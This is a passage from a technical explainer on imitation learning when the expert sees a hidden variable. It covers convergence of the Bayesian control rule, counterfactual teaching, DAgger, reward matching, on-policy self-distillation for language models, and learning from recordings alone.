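The imitator thus keeps following the true expert's policy with at least a fixed probability at every step. The *core* of $\theta^*$ is the set of hypotheses that this isn't guaranteed to rule out. A hypothesis $\theta$ is outside the core if, for any fixed positive probability, the expected evidence against $\theta$ grows without limit whenever the imitator follows the true expert with at least that probability at each step.

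Given boundedness, the weight of every hypothesis outside the core goes to zero with probability 1 (Theorem 2). The steps on which the imitator followed the true expert supply unlimited evidence, and each of the other groups of steps can reduce that evidence by at most $C$.

In the example with regions A and B, hypothesis 2 is outside the core of hypothesis 1 because expert 1 visits region B. Ortega and Braun then change the example so that both experts stay in region A but behave differently there. Now neither expert's behaviour can distinguish the two hypotheses, so each is in the core of the other. Their relative weights don't change, so the imitator keeps mixing two different policies.

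A further assumption, *consistency*, excludes this case. If a hypothesis is in the core of $\theta^*$, its expert's action probabilities must approach those of the true expert. Theorem 3 states that if every divergence process is bounded and all hypotheses are consistent with each other, then

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a_t \mid h_t) \to \pi_{\text{exp}}(a_t \mid s_t, \theta^*) \quad \text{almost surely as } t \to \infty.$$

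Ortega and Braun prove this by splitting the average into two parts. Hypotheses outside the core contribute less and less because their weights vanish. Those inside it all assign nearly the same action probabilities, so it doesn't matter how the remaining weight is divided among them.

### Why the bandit converges without boundedness

Boundedness is a strong assumption because the sum of independent random terms typically strays from its expected value by an amount proportional to the square root of the number of terms. In the five-armed bandit of the previous section, each pull of the best arm or of a particular wrong arm $w$ raises $d_t$ by $\ln 3$ (about 1.10) with probability 0.75 and lowers it by the same amount with probability 0.25. The standard deviation is about 0.95 for one pull, 95 for 10,000 such pulls and 950 for a million. No constant $C$ bounds these deviations, so the bandit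 violates the assumption, as does almost any task in which the feedback stays noisy.

The imitator converges in the bandit anyway, because the evidence grows faster than its fluctuations. Whichever arm is best, the expert pulls every arm with probability at least 0.1, so any average of the experts' policies does too. The imitator therefore pulls the best arm or $w$ at least 20% of the time, which adds at least 0.11 to $d_t$ per step on average.

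| Steps | Expected evidence against $w$, at least | Standard deviation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 83 |
| 1,000,000 | 110,000 | 835 |

*Thompson Sampling for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes with Uninformative Actions* (Gimelfarb and Kim, 2023) makes this precise by splitting $d_t$ into the sum of its expected increases and a remainder whose change at each step has mean zero given the past. If the remainder never changes by more than $c$ in one step, Azuma's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds $xt$ in size by $2e^{-x^2t/(2c^2)}$, for any $x > 0$. The sum of these probabilities over all $t$ is finite, so the remainder almost surely exceeds $xt$ in size only finitely many times. Choosing any $x$ below 0.11 then shows that $d_t$ goes to infinity.

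So the bandit imitator ends up pulling each arm as often as the expert does. Once it is nearly certain of the best arm, the odds of each wrong arm typically fall by about a third per step.

This argument relied on the expert sometimes pulling bad arms. If the expert always pulls the best arm, an imitator could in principle neglect the right arm, so the proof needs a replacement for Theorem 1. A standard result from probability theory provides one without assuming boundedness. If $\theta^*$ is the truth, the expected value of $1/p_{\text{int}}(\theta^* \mid h_t)$ after the next result is at most its current value, whatever action the imitator takes. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the weight of the truth never falls below $\delta P(\theta^*)$. With five equally likely arms, there is at least a 95% chance that the weight of the right arm never falls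 below 0.01. The imitator then keeps pulling that arm at least 1% of the time, which is enough to rule out the others eventually.

Not every action has to be informative, either. Gimelfarb and Kim require only one state in which the best action is informative under every hypothesis, provided the agent returns to that state often enough. In one of their examples, a manager opens or closes a queue without knowing how often customers arrive. While the queue is closed, the manager doesn't see arrivals and learns nothing. But if the toll is high enough, an empty queue is worth opening at any arrival rate, so the manager keeps getting information. For finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses, they prove that the expected weight on wrong hypotheses then falls exponentially with time.

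Convergence fails if the evidence stops coming. Ortega and Braun describe a task in which the agent gets a reward only after taking the same action $k$ times in a row, where $k$ grows over time as $10\sqrt{t}$. The right action is A in one environment and B in the other, and the agent can't distinguish the two until the first reward. An agent that sticks to one action can complete a streak by step 100. The Bayesian control rule starts with equal weights and redraws its hypothesis at every step, so it chooses between A and B at random and in most runs never completes a streak.

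Ortega and Braun attribute this failure to a violation of boundedness, but their definition of the core suggests another explanation, a violation of consistency. When the imitator follows the true expert on only half of the steps, hardly any evidence ever accumulates to distinguish the two environments, so each is in the other's core. Consistency would then require the experts for the two environments to act alike, but they always act differently.

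### What consistency asks of the expert

Consistency means that the expert acts only on knowledge that the results of its actions would reveal. If two latents can't be told apart from those results, the expert must behave the same way in both.

Ortega and Braun compare this to the *sure-thing principle* in decision theory, which holds that a choice between two options shouldn't depend on circumstances in which both lead to the same outcome. An expert who maximises a visible reward has good reason to obey it. Suppose again that both experts stay in region A, where the two hypotheses agree on everything, including the rewards. Each expert's policy then earns the same reward under both hypotheses, so if one policy were better, both experts would choose it. They can differ only if the policies are equally good.

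In imitation learning, however, the learner doesn't see the reward. Two hypotheses can therefore predict the same observations but require different actions. Suppose a household robot learns from a person who has been told whether a guest wants tea or coffee. The kettle and cups work the same way in both cases. If the robot never sees how the guest reacts, $d_t$ stays at zero, and a robot that started with equal weights will prepare the wrong drink half the time. More experience in the kitchen won't help, because the task is not identifiable. If the robot can see the guest's reaction, the two hypotheses make different predictions and it can learn which drink to make.

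Consistency is sufficient but not necessary for convergence. In one two-armed bandit, everyone knows that the safe arm pays out half the time. The other arm pays out with probability 0.9 or 0.1, and only the expert knows which. If the true probability is 0.1, the expert always pulls the safe arm, which never reveals anything about the other arm. The false hypothesis, 0.9, is therefore in the core of the true one, but under it the expert would pull the other arm, which violates consistency.

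The imitator still converges. As long as the false hypothesis has some weight, the imitator sometimes draws it and pulls the bad arm, which provides the missing evidence. In the drinks example, acting on the false hypothesis provides no such evidence.

The safe arm also shows why the theorem gives no rate. Each pull of the bad arm typically divides the odds of the false hypothesis by about six, but the imitator pulls that arm only with probability equal to the hypothesis's weight, so the pulls become rarer as the weight falls. The weight therefore typically falls only about as fast as $1/t$, whereas in the five-armed bandit it falls exponentially.

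### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3 compares the imitator's action probabilities with the expert's along the imitator's own history, even if the expert would never have reached the same situations. An imitator that slides its car into a ditch while learning about the ice still matches the expert in this sense if it then acts as the informed driver would in the ditch. Whether its average reward also catches up depends on whether it can recover from such mistakes.

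The theorem also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true and starts with a positive weight. For each hypothesis, the designer needs a correct model of the environment and a correct copy of the expert's policy. Ortega and Braun acknowledge that constructing these can be difficult or even intractable. An imitator that starts with only recordings has to learn these models and policies, or learn a policy that does the same job.

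### Beyond finitely many hypotheses

Ortega and Braun prove convergence only for finite sets of hypotheses, but many latents, such as a road's grip, vary continuously. They suggest dividing a continuous set into essentially different regions and choosing one hypothesis to represent each, but they leave the proof to future work. They also simulated the rule on ten-armed bandits whose payout probabilities could take any value between 0 and 1. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the rule's performance after 1,000 steps was about as good as that of the Gittins index, a method that is optimal for bandits with discounted rewards but needs lengthy computation in advance.

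*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory to countably infinite sets of environments. Leike and colleagues call the two assumptions of the 2010 proof "arguably quite strong" and use neither. Their agent draws an environment and follows the best policy for it for longer before drawing again, a remedy that Ortega and Braun also suggest for the streak task. They prove that the expected difference between the agent's future discounted reward and the best achievable one goes to zero. For an imitator, this corresponds to experts who act optimally in their own environments.

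This guarantee is weaker than almost sure convergence, and Leike and colleagues give an example in which only the weaker one holds. In one environment, a detour never leads to a reward. In each of infinitely many others, it leads to a large reward only after some step $k$, which differs between environments. Checking the detour at step 1,000 rules out every environment with $k$ up to 1,000 but none of the later ones. If the detour is worthless, the agent still checks it infinitely often, although the probability of a check at any given time goes to zero. Each check loses at least a fixed amount of reward. With finitely many hypotheses, the checks would end once the last possible $k$ had passed.

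Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new environment at every step could restore almost sure convergence, under strong assumptions about discounting. But drawing at every step makes the Bayesian control rule fail in the streak task. Their proof gives no rate, and it doesn't extend to continuous sets because it assumes the true environment has a positive initial probability, whereas any single value in a continuous set normally has probability zero.

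*Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes* (Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal, 2024) keeps the set of hypotheses finite but allows continuous states and actions. It proves that the expected weight on wrong hypotheses falls exponentially if every action in every state is informative. It also proves that the weight on the true hypothesis goes to 1 almost surely, under the additional assumption that this weight has a limit. That assumption appears to be unnecessary, because the exponential bound makes the expected sum over time of the weight on wrong hypotheses finite, so that weight goes to zero almost surely. For continuous sets of hypotheses, Adelman and colleagues point to a 2019 analysis by Banjević and Kim, which gives performance guarantees for the long-run average cost.

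## Training methods that let the learner act

The Bayesian control rule needs a model of the environment and a copy of the expert's policy for every hypothesis. A neural network with memory can learn to act the same way without either, and without ever seeing the latent. It has to train on episodes in which it chooses the actions itself, while an expert who knows the latent provides the action the expert would have taken.

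### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues call this method *counterfactual teaching*. They assume a designer who can run many training episodes with different latents and can consult the expert throughout. One episode runs as follows:

1. The designer draws a latent $\theta$ from $P(\theta)$ and shows it to the expert but not to the agent.
2. The agent assigns a probability to each action that the expert might take next, given the history so far.
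3. The agent draws its own action from these probabilities.
4. The expert reveals which action they would have taken in this situation. The agent's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to that action.
5. The environment responds to the agent's action. The agent's action and the response enter its memory, but the expert's action does not. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

The loss depends on the agent's prediction, not on the action it draws. If the agent gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9 and then drew a different action, its loss is still about 0.1. When the training algorithm works backwards from the loss to the network's weights, it must treat the drawn action as a fixed input. Otherwise it would also adjust the agent's earlier choices to make the expert's later answers easier to predict. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network adapts to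 each new episode only through its memory.

To see why this produces the interventional policy, consider how often a latent $\theta$ and a history $h_t$ occur together during training:

$$P(\theta)\,P(s_1 \mid \theta)\prod_{i<t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,P(s_{i+1} \mid s_i, a_i, \theta).$$

The agent never saw $\theta$, so its action probabilities $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ are the same for every latent and cancel when we compute how likely each latent is given the history. This leaves the interventional belief $p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t)$. Across all training episodes that pass through $h_t$, the expert's answers therefore follow the interventional policy, $\sum_\theta p_{\text{int}}(\theta \mid h_t)\,\pi_{\text{exp}}(a \mid s_t, \theta)$. The logarithmic loss is smallest when the agent predicts exactly these frequencies. In cloning, the expert's action probabilities $\pi_{\text{exp}}(a_i \mid s_i,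 \theta)$ depend on $\theta$ and do not cancel, so the same loss leads to the conditional policy.

The five-armed bandit shows the difference after a single failed pull. Before the pull, the expert is equally likely to choose each arm, at 20%. In the recordings, the expert pulls the failed arm again about 27% of the time, because the first pull was probably of the best arm. When the agent made the first pull at random, the expert recommends that arm only about 14% of the time. A clone therefore learns to raise the probability of pulling an arm after it fails, while an agent with counterfactual teaching learns to lower it.

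Ortega and colleagues also train the agent to predict the environment's responses, which they call *factual teaching*. They note, however, that the loss on actions alone may be enough to learn the policy.

### The same data as DAgger, for a different reason

DAgger collects the same kind of answers from the expert, but its inventors used them to prevent compounding errors. Ortega and colleagues point out that this benefit shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert, whereas the expert's answers remain necessary when a latent variable is hidden from the learner.

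DAgger can learn the interventional policy only if the learner's input includes its history. Many applications of DAgger give the learner only the current state, so it cannot accumulate evidence about the latent variable.

DAgger also keeps the data from earlier rounds, when the learner followed a different policy. This does no harm if the input is the complete history. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the correct belief about a hidden state, given the complete history, is the same for every policy that could have produced that history without seeing the state. The expert's original recordings are an exception because the expert saw the state. They bias the learner towards the conditional policy, although their share of the data shrinks with every round.

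A learner that remembers only its last few steps may have chosen one of those actions because of an observation it has since forgotten. The action then carries real information about the latent. To exclude this effect from their analysis, Song and colleagues have the learner act at random during the remembered steps while it collects training data.

### Matching the expert's average reward

Counterfactual teaching brings the learner's action probabilities close to the right ones, but this does not determine how much reward the learner collects. Swamy and colleagues call a policy *asymptotically value-equivalent* if its average imitation gap (AIG) goes to zero as the episode gets longer:

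$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \text{AIG}(\pi, T) = 0.$$

The learner cannot see the reward, so Swamy and colleagues use *moments*, functions of the situation and the action that the learner tries to match. A moment can be a possible reward function or a possible *Q-function*, which gives the total future reward from taking an action now and following a particular policy afterwards.

They assume that the history eventually stands in for the latent. Under *asymptotic moment identifiability*, every moment $f(s, a, \theta)$ has a counterpart $\tilde f(h, a)$ that uses only the history, such that

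$$\lim_{t \to \infty}\; \sup_{\pi,\,a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[f(s_t, a, \theta) - \tilde f(h_t, a)\big] = 0.$$

In the bandit, $f$ could be 1 for the right arm and 0 for the others. Its counterpart $\tilde f$ is 1 for the arm with the highest share of positive feedback so far.

The supremum over $\pi$ makes this a strong assumption, because the history must contain the relevant information under every policy the learner might follow. In Ortega and Braun's examples, by contrast, the evidence depended on what the imitator did. In Swamy and colleagues' bandit, added exploration noise keeps the learner pulling every arm. Their theorem therefore assumes enough exploration without establishing how it arises.

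They also need mistakes to be repairable. Their *recoverability constant* $H$, like $u$ in DAgger's bound, measures the largest effect of a single action if the expert takes over afterwards:

$$H = \sup_{s,\,a,\,\theta,\,Q} \big|\,Q(s, a, \theta) - \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi_{\text{exp}}}\,Q(s, a', \theta)\,\big|.$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all functions that could be the expert's Q-function. In the bandit, a wrong pull loses at most one step's reward, so $H$ is at most 1.

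Three error measures describe the learner at step $t$. The on-policy error $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ compares the learner's action with the expert's in the learner's own episodes. The off-policy error $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ compares their actions in the expert's episodes. The reward-matching error $\epsilon_{\text{rew}}(t)$ compares the rewards each collects in its own episodes. All three use the least favourable moment in the class.

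Theorem 5.4 gives a bound for each type of method:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \text{AIG} \le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty), \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty} \text{AIG} \le \epsilon_{\text{rew}}(\infty), \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty} \text{AIG} \le \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta_{\text{off}}(t)\big).$$

The symbol $\epsilon(\infty)$ stands for the error that remains at late steps, and $\delta_{\text{off}}(t)$ for the error from replacing the latent with the history. The on-policy bounds don't depend on what happens early in the episode, while the off-policy bound sums every error from the first step on.

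### Why early errors count against a clone

The difference comes from two ways of writing the same quantity. Let $J$ be the expected total reward. The *performance difference lemma*, a standard result in reinforcement learning, breaks the gap into one term per step:

$$J(\pi_{\text{exp}}) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\text{exp}}(\text{expert's action}) - Q^{\text{exp}}(\text{learner's action})\big].$$

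This version measures, at each step of the learner's episodes, the loss from the learner's action if the expert acts from then on. Each of these terms is at most $H$ times the on-policy error at that step, up to a constant factor. Their average over the $T$ steps is therefore at most $H$ times the average error, up to the same factor. If the errors approach some value, their average approaches the same value, so a finite number of early mistakes doesn't affect the limit.

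The lemma also works with the roles reversed:

$$J(\pi_{\text{exp}}) - J(\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\text{exp}}\big[Q^{\pi}(\text{expert's action}) - Q^{\pi}(\text{learner's action})\big].$$

Cloning controls only this second version, because its training data follows the expert's episodes. In this version, the learner acts from then on, and its training does not ensure that it can recover from a mistake, so a single wrong action can worsen its total performance by an amount proportional to $T$. Dividing by $T$ cancels this factor and leaves the sum of the errors.

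Suppose the error at step $t$ is $1/t$. Over 1,000 steps, the average error is about 0.0075, so with $H = 5$ the on-policy bound is about 0.04. The off-policy bound uses the sum of the errors, which is about 7.5. This is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 2 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. Faster learning does not bring the off-policy bound to zero, because the sum is at least as large as the error at the first step. With a hidden latent, that error is usually substantial.

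An upper bound alone does not show that clones do this badly. Theorem 5.5 states that in some problems, an off-policy learner's error goes to zero but its gap does not. In the proof, a learner walks along a cliff and falls off at step $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$. After falling, it receives no reward for the rest of the episode.

The proof miscalculates the gap. It adds up the probabilities of falling at each step as if a learner could fall more than once, so the gap grows without limit, which is impossible with bounded rewards. The correct probability of still being on the cliff after $t$ steps is $1/(t+1)$, so the learner is certain to fall eventually and its average reward goes to zero. The gap becomes as large as it can be in this problem, so the theorem's conclusion holds despite the error.

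The cliff has no hidden latent, however, and a fall is final for the expert too, so $H$ grows with $T$ and the on-policy bound doesn't help either. A bandit with five arms separates the methods better. Suppose one arm pays 1 and the others pay 0, the feedback is noisy, and the expert always pulls the arm that pays 1. On the expert's recordings, a clone errs only on the first pull, with probability 0.8, and then correctly predicts that the expert will repeat the same arm, so its errors add up to 0.8. When it acts on its own, it picks an arm at random and repeats it forever, so its average gap is also 0.8, as predicted from that sum. Any mistake can be corrected on the next pull, and the interventional policy does correct its mistakes, so its average gap goes to zero.

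Theorem 5.7 describes how to find a policy with a small gap by treating training as a game. One player chooses the policy, and the other chooses the moment on which the learner and expert differ most. If some available policy has errors that go to zero, solving the game to within $\epsilon$ gives an average gap of at most $\epsilon$ for reward matching and $H\epsilon$ for the method that queries the expert.

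### Two running robots

Swamy and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. Each episode had a random target speed, which the expert could see. The reward at each step was 1 minus the deviation from the target speed, minus a penalty for strong motor commands.

The HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot that moves in a plane, performed the running task mentioned earlier, in which the learner knew only whether it was too fast or too slow. Its target speed was between 0 and 3. The Ant, a four-legged robot, had a target speed between 0 and 1.5, which the learner could not see until step 200. The experts' average total reward was 560 for the HalfCheetah and 300 for the Ant.

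Cloning and DAgger each trained two networks, one that received only the current state and one that received the last five states and four actions. All learners started with the same 25 demonstrations, and DAgger then went through nine rounds of acting and labelling. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps.

History made the cloned policy worse on both the Ant and the HalfCheetah. It did not sharply reduce DAgger's reward, and it helped DAgger predict the expert's actions more accurately, although on the HalfCheetah this advantage appeared only later in the episode. When the Ant's target speed became visible at step 200, every method's error dropped, and DAgger's dropped most.

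The clones probably failed because of a clue in the recordings. The expert made the robot move at the target speed, so the robot's movement is a good clue to that speed. A clone that relies on this clue will tend to keep whatever speed it already has.

The comparison between cloning and DAgger is less controlled than the comparison between cloning with and without history. Both methods had about the same number of training updates, but DAgger's rounds added 180 labelled episodes on the HalfCheetah and 225 on the Ant, which made its final dataset eight to ten times as large as the clone's. Extra data cannot explain why history hurt cloning, because both clones had the same 25 demonstrations. Overfitting to so few demonstrations might explain part of the harm, but Vuorio and colleagues found the same failure with an unlimited supply of expert episodes.

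### What each method needs

| Method | What training requires | Bound on the average gap in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Recordings | Sum of all errors |
| DAgger, counterfactual teaching | An environment to act in and an expert who answers queries | $H$ times the late error |
| Reward matching | Recordings and an environment to practise in | Late error |

An expert who answers queries must know the latent of the episode the learner is acting in. For the self-driving car, a human would have to know that day's forecast, watch the car's mistakes and say how they would drive from there. In robotics, the expert is usually another network inside a simulator, where the designers know every latent and can query the expert as often as they like.

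The best-known form of reward matching, generative adversarial imitation learning, trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The learner then trains by reinforcement learning to make the two indistinguishable. The discriminator needs the history as input, or the latent if a simulator provides it. If its input were only a single speed at a time, a car that drove fast on icy days and slowly on dry ones could be indistinguishable from the expert, as long as its overall mix of speeds matched the expert's.

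Recoverability still matters, even though it does not appear in the reward-matching bound. A learner that has fallen off a cliff collects no reward at any later step, so its error at those steps stays large.

A learner with only recordings can use neither method, because no recording shows what the expert would have done after the learner's own mistake. Vuorio and colleagues designed their variational method to address this problem.

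### When students of informed teachers catch up

In robotics, *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* pairs a student that has memory with a teacher that labels the states the student reaches. It also describes VIRAL, a system that uses behavior cloning and DAgger to train camera-controlled humanoid robots. Work since 2025 has clarified when this approach is enough.

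Song and colleagues compared DAgger and cloning with reinforcement learning directly from images. Their teacher saw the exact state of a simulated walker, dog or humanoid, and the student saw the last three images. With deterministic dynamics, DAgger had the best final performance on all three tasks and learned faster than reinforcement learning. Cloning kept up on the walker but fell behind on the other two. Song and colleagues leave open whether latching caused this, since their students saw past images but not past actions.

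Song and colleagues explain why it matters whether the state changes randomly. Suppose each observation shows the true state, except with a small probability $\delta$, when it may be misleading. If the state changes deterministically and the total reward is at most 1, an ideal on-policy student can combine evidence across observations and loses only order $\delta$ in total, regardless of the episode length $T$. If the state changes randomly, each step adds new uncertainty. They construct a case in which the difference between the student's and the teacher's episodes grows in proportion to $\delta T$ until it reaches a constant, however much history the student uses.

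Song and colleagues found similar results with the humanoid. When they added random noise to its motors, reinforcement learning overtook DAgger at the higher noise levels, and longer histories did not help DAgger. A latent that stays fixed during the episode is a more favourable case for DAgger, because nothing in the dynamics makes old evidence about it obsolete.

### When asking the expert makes things worse

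DAgger can also fail when the latent is fixed and easy to check. In *Distilling Realizable Students from Unrealizable Teachers*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to find an object in one of three drawers. The teacher knew which drawer held the object, but the student knew only which drawers it had already opened. They also tested a four-room search and a task of pushing a block to one of three possible goals.

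Cloning did about as well as chance, because the robot picked one of the teacher's routes and did not recover if that route was wrong. DAgger failed entirely. When the robot faces three closed drawers, the teacher points to the left, middle or right one, depending on where the object is. A robot that matches these labels heads for one drawer, then another, and makes no steady progress towards any.

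Ortega and Braun's streak task has the same problem. Opening a drawer would reveal whether it holds the object, but a robot that switches its target drawer at every step may never open one. Swamy and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, because it requires that the student get the evidence under every policy it might follow.

Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. In the first, the student queries the teacher only in situations that the teacher's own episodes do not cover, such as after opening a wrong drawer. In the second, the student trains by reinforcement learning and starts its episodes from situations the teacher has passed through, including those in which the teacher took over from the student. In the drawer task, selective querying succeeded in 78% of episodes in simulation and 66% on a real robot. The reinforcement learning method was almost perfect in simulation and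 succeeded in all 12 episodes on the real robot.

Copying an informed teacher can be a poor choice even when the task involves no search. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a choice between two doors that are equally likely to be the correct one. The left door gives a reward of 2 if it is correct, and the right door gives 1. The teacher knows which door is correct and always opens it. The student doesn't know, so it learns to open each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn 1. The teacher's choices show which door is better in each case but not by how much, and a student that can't tell the cases apart needs both.

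### Language models as their own teachers

Language model developers have adopted a close relative of counterfactual teaching called *on-policy self-distillation*. Robert and Qader (2026) review the field, which already has more than 200 works, in *One Symptom, Three Levers*. The student model writes a solution to a problem. A copy of the same model, which also sees a reference solution, then gives probabilities for the next word or word fragment at each point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's.

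In mathematics, this method matched or exceeded a common form of reinforcement learning while using far less generated text. The student wrote one attempt of up to 1,024 word fragments per problem, while the reinforcement learning method used eight of up to 16,000 each. The main failure is *collapse*, in which the model uses a narrower range of solution paths. Robert and Qader report that extensions of the method lowered some reasoning models' scores by up to 17%.

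Part of the difficulty is that the teacher sees a reference solution and the student does not. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) shows that the best possible student averages the teacher's predictions over all the reference solutions the teacher might have seen. Its remaining loss is the *mutual information* between the teacher's next word and the reference solution, given the text so far, which measures how much the reference changes the teacher's prediction. In the bandit, the corresponding quantity goes to zero as the imitator identifies the best arm. But a model writing a proof gets no response from an environment, so its own text gives it no new evidence about the reference.

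The remaining loss can also distort training. *DemoPSD* (2026) reports that the student improves quickly at first but then begins to memorise links between training problems and their solutions, which do not help it solve new problems.

*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a reference solution helps a small model recover from a wrong start. The teacher, a copy of the model that was given the solution, still reached the right answer in 77% of cases, compared with 37% for the student. An unrelated reference gave no such advantage. The teacher therefore has most to offer when its choices depend most on information the student can't see.

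In an extreme case, the student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. *PAST* (2026) describes a task in which a model writes $T$ binary digits and succeeds if they are all the same. The student starts by choosing each digit at random. The teacher knows a hidden digit and always writes that one, so it never fails. But nothing the student has written reveals the hidden digit, so the teacher's recommendations average out to half zeros and half ones at every position. The student already chooses digits in those proportions, so training doesn't change its behavior. With ten digits, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts.

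A model trained to clone the teacher's finished strings would do much better. It would learn to choose the first digit at random and then repeat it, which always succeeds. It would wrongly treat its own first digit as evidence about the hidden one, but this helps because the task rewards only consistency. The cloned robot in the drawer task may have benefited in the same way, since it at least committed to one drawer, while the DAgger student did not.

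Training on a teacher's complete solutions therefore remains attractive in some tasks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) does this and also trains the teacher to stay close to what the student would write. In robotics, *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) notes that developers often follow imitation with reinforcement learning to close the remaining gap, while *RAIL* (2026) restricts the teacher from the start to information the student can recover.

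## Learning from recordings when the expert cannot be asked

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert who can say what to do after each of the learner's own actions. A company that has only recordings of human drivers has no such expert. Ortega and colleagues explain what goes wrong if the company uses the recordings instead.

Suppose the learner trains on a recording from the five-armed bandit in which the expert first pulled arm 3, but the learner draws arm 1 as its own action. The recording can't continue, because it contains neither the payout arm 1 would have given nor the choice the expert would have made after seeing it.

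Switching to another recording that starts with arm 1 doesn't solve the problem, because the latent may be different in that recording. When the expert starts with arm 1, arm 1 is the best arm 60% of the time and pays out on 55% of first pulls. When a learner picks arm 1 blindly, those figures are only 20% and 35%. Training on such spliced episodes would cause self-delusion again, because it would teach the learner that its random choices tend to be right.

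More data does not help either. Even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of actions and results, the expert's knowledge of the latent would still determine how often each sequence occurred. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem and concluded that solving it requires assumptions about the latent.

### Different worlds, identical recordings

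A small change to the bandit shows why assumptions are necessary. Suppose the expert pulls the same arm throughout an episode, and that arm pays out 75% of the time. The recordings never show how often the other arms pay. If they pay 25% of the time, a failed pull should lower the learner's belief that it has found the expert's arm from 0.20 to 0.08. If they also pay 75% of the time, and the expert prefers one arm for some other reason, a failed pull should leave the belief at 0.20. The recordings are the same in both cases, so no method can determine from them alone which interventional policy is correct.

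Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, prove that imitation can fail even when the learner sees the latent while acting and only the recordings omit it. The learner in their setting can also practise in the environment, but without seeing rewards. Swamy and colleagues point out that their own problem differs because the learner never sees the latent.

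The impossibility result applies when the latent does not affect how actions change the state, and when latents may be more or less common now than in the recordings. If there are at least as many latents as actions, two different expert policies can produce the same frequencies of states and actions. Each policy is the best possible under one reward function and the worst possible under another.

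The proof for two latents and two actions fits the earlier example of a robot that serves tea or coffee. Suppose a red or blue card tells the expert which drink a guest wants. The robot can see the card, but the recordings leave it out and show only that 70% of guests got tea. This fits two explanations: either red means tea and 70% of the cards were red, or blue means tea and 70% were blue. A robot that chooses the wrong explanation serves every guest the wrong drink, which is worse than ignoring the cards and guessing.

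If the robot knew that 70% of the cards in the recordings were red, it could conclude that red means tea. Knowing the proportion would not help if the cards were split evenly. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, without more information, the learner can't rule out any deterministic policy that reproduces the expert's frequencies. They call these policies the *ambiguity set* and suggest picking one at random at the start of each episode, so that the learner is at least not wrong every time.

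Another experiment used a simulated recommender system with 100 expert recordings, in which the latent variable described the user. When the mix of users matched the recordings, the imitator reached the optimal score. As the mix shifted towards a mirror image of the recorded one, the score fell until the policy was catastrophic, although it still did well on the imitator's own training measure.

Imitation is more feasible when the latent affects how the environment behaves but not which outcomes are good. On the icy road, for instance, the goal is the same in any weather. In such cases, a learner that reproduces the expert's frequencies of states and actions also gets the expert's average reward. If the mix of latents has not changed, the learner's policy is therefore optimal.

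Tennenholtz and colleagues state that the policy is optimal even if the mix of latents has changed, provided that every current latent also occurred in the recordings. But they prove only that the learner earns as much as the expert did in the recordings, which may no longer be the best possible. Suppose a bridge was closed on half of the recorded days, and the expert took a slower road then. If the bridge is now always open, a learner that still takes the slower road half the time matches the recorded frequencies but arrives late more often than necessary.

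### When recordings are enough

Vuorio and colleagues prove that recordings alone can determine the interventional policy if each one shows what every action does. They assume infinitely many recordings, each infinitely long, and a latent that stays fixed within each recording. They also assume that the environment is *recurrent* under the expert's policy, meaning that the expert takes every action in every state infinitely often.

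The proof treats each recording as a hypothesis about the current episode. In recording $i$, the learner counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, which gives an estimate $\hat p_i(s' \mid s, a)$ of the dynamics. It also counts how often the expert took each action in each state, which gives an estimate $\hat\pi_i(a \mid s)$ of the expert's policy. Because the latent was fixed, both estimates become exact as the recording gets longer. When the learner later acts, it weights each recording by how well its dynamics explain the results so far:

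$$\hat p_{\text{int}}(i \mid h_t) \propto \prod_{j<t} \hat p_i(s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j), \qquad \hat\pi_{\text{int}}(a \mid h_t) = \sum_i \hat p_{\text{int}}(i \mid h_t)\,\hat\pi_i(a \mid s_t).$$

The weights do not include the expert's action probabilities, so the learner does not treat its own actions as evidence about the latent. With infinitely many recordings, each latent value occurs with frequency $P(\theta)$, so the average over recordings equals the average over latents in the interventional policy. The learner does not need to be given the latent or the number of values it can take.

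In the original five-armed bandit, a long recording shows how often each arm pays out and how often the expert pulls it. Suppose the learner pulls arm 2 and gets nothing. Recordings in which arm 2 was the best arm are then weighted by 0.25, the best arm's failure rate, and the others by 0.75. The first group's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 8%, and the learner has about a 14% chance of pulling arm 2 next. The interventional policy gives the same numbers.

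This procedure avoids the problem of continuing a recording after the learner has departed from it. Every recording contains many pulls of arm 2 under that recording's latent, so the learner doesn't need to find another recording that begins with arm 2.

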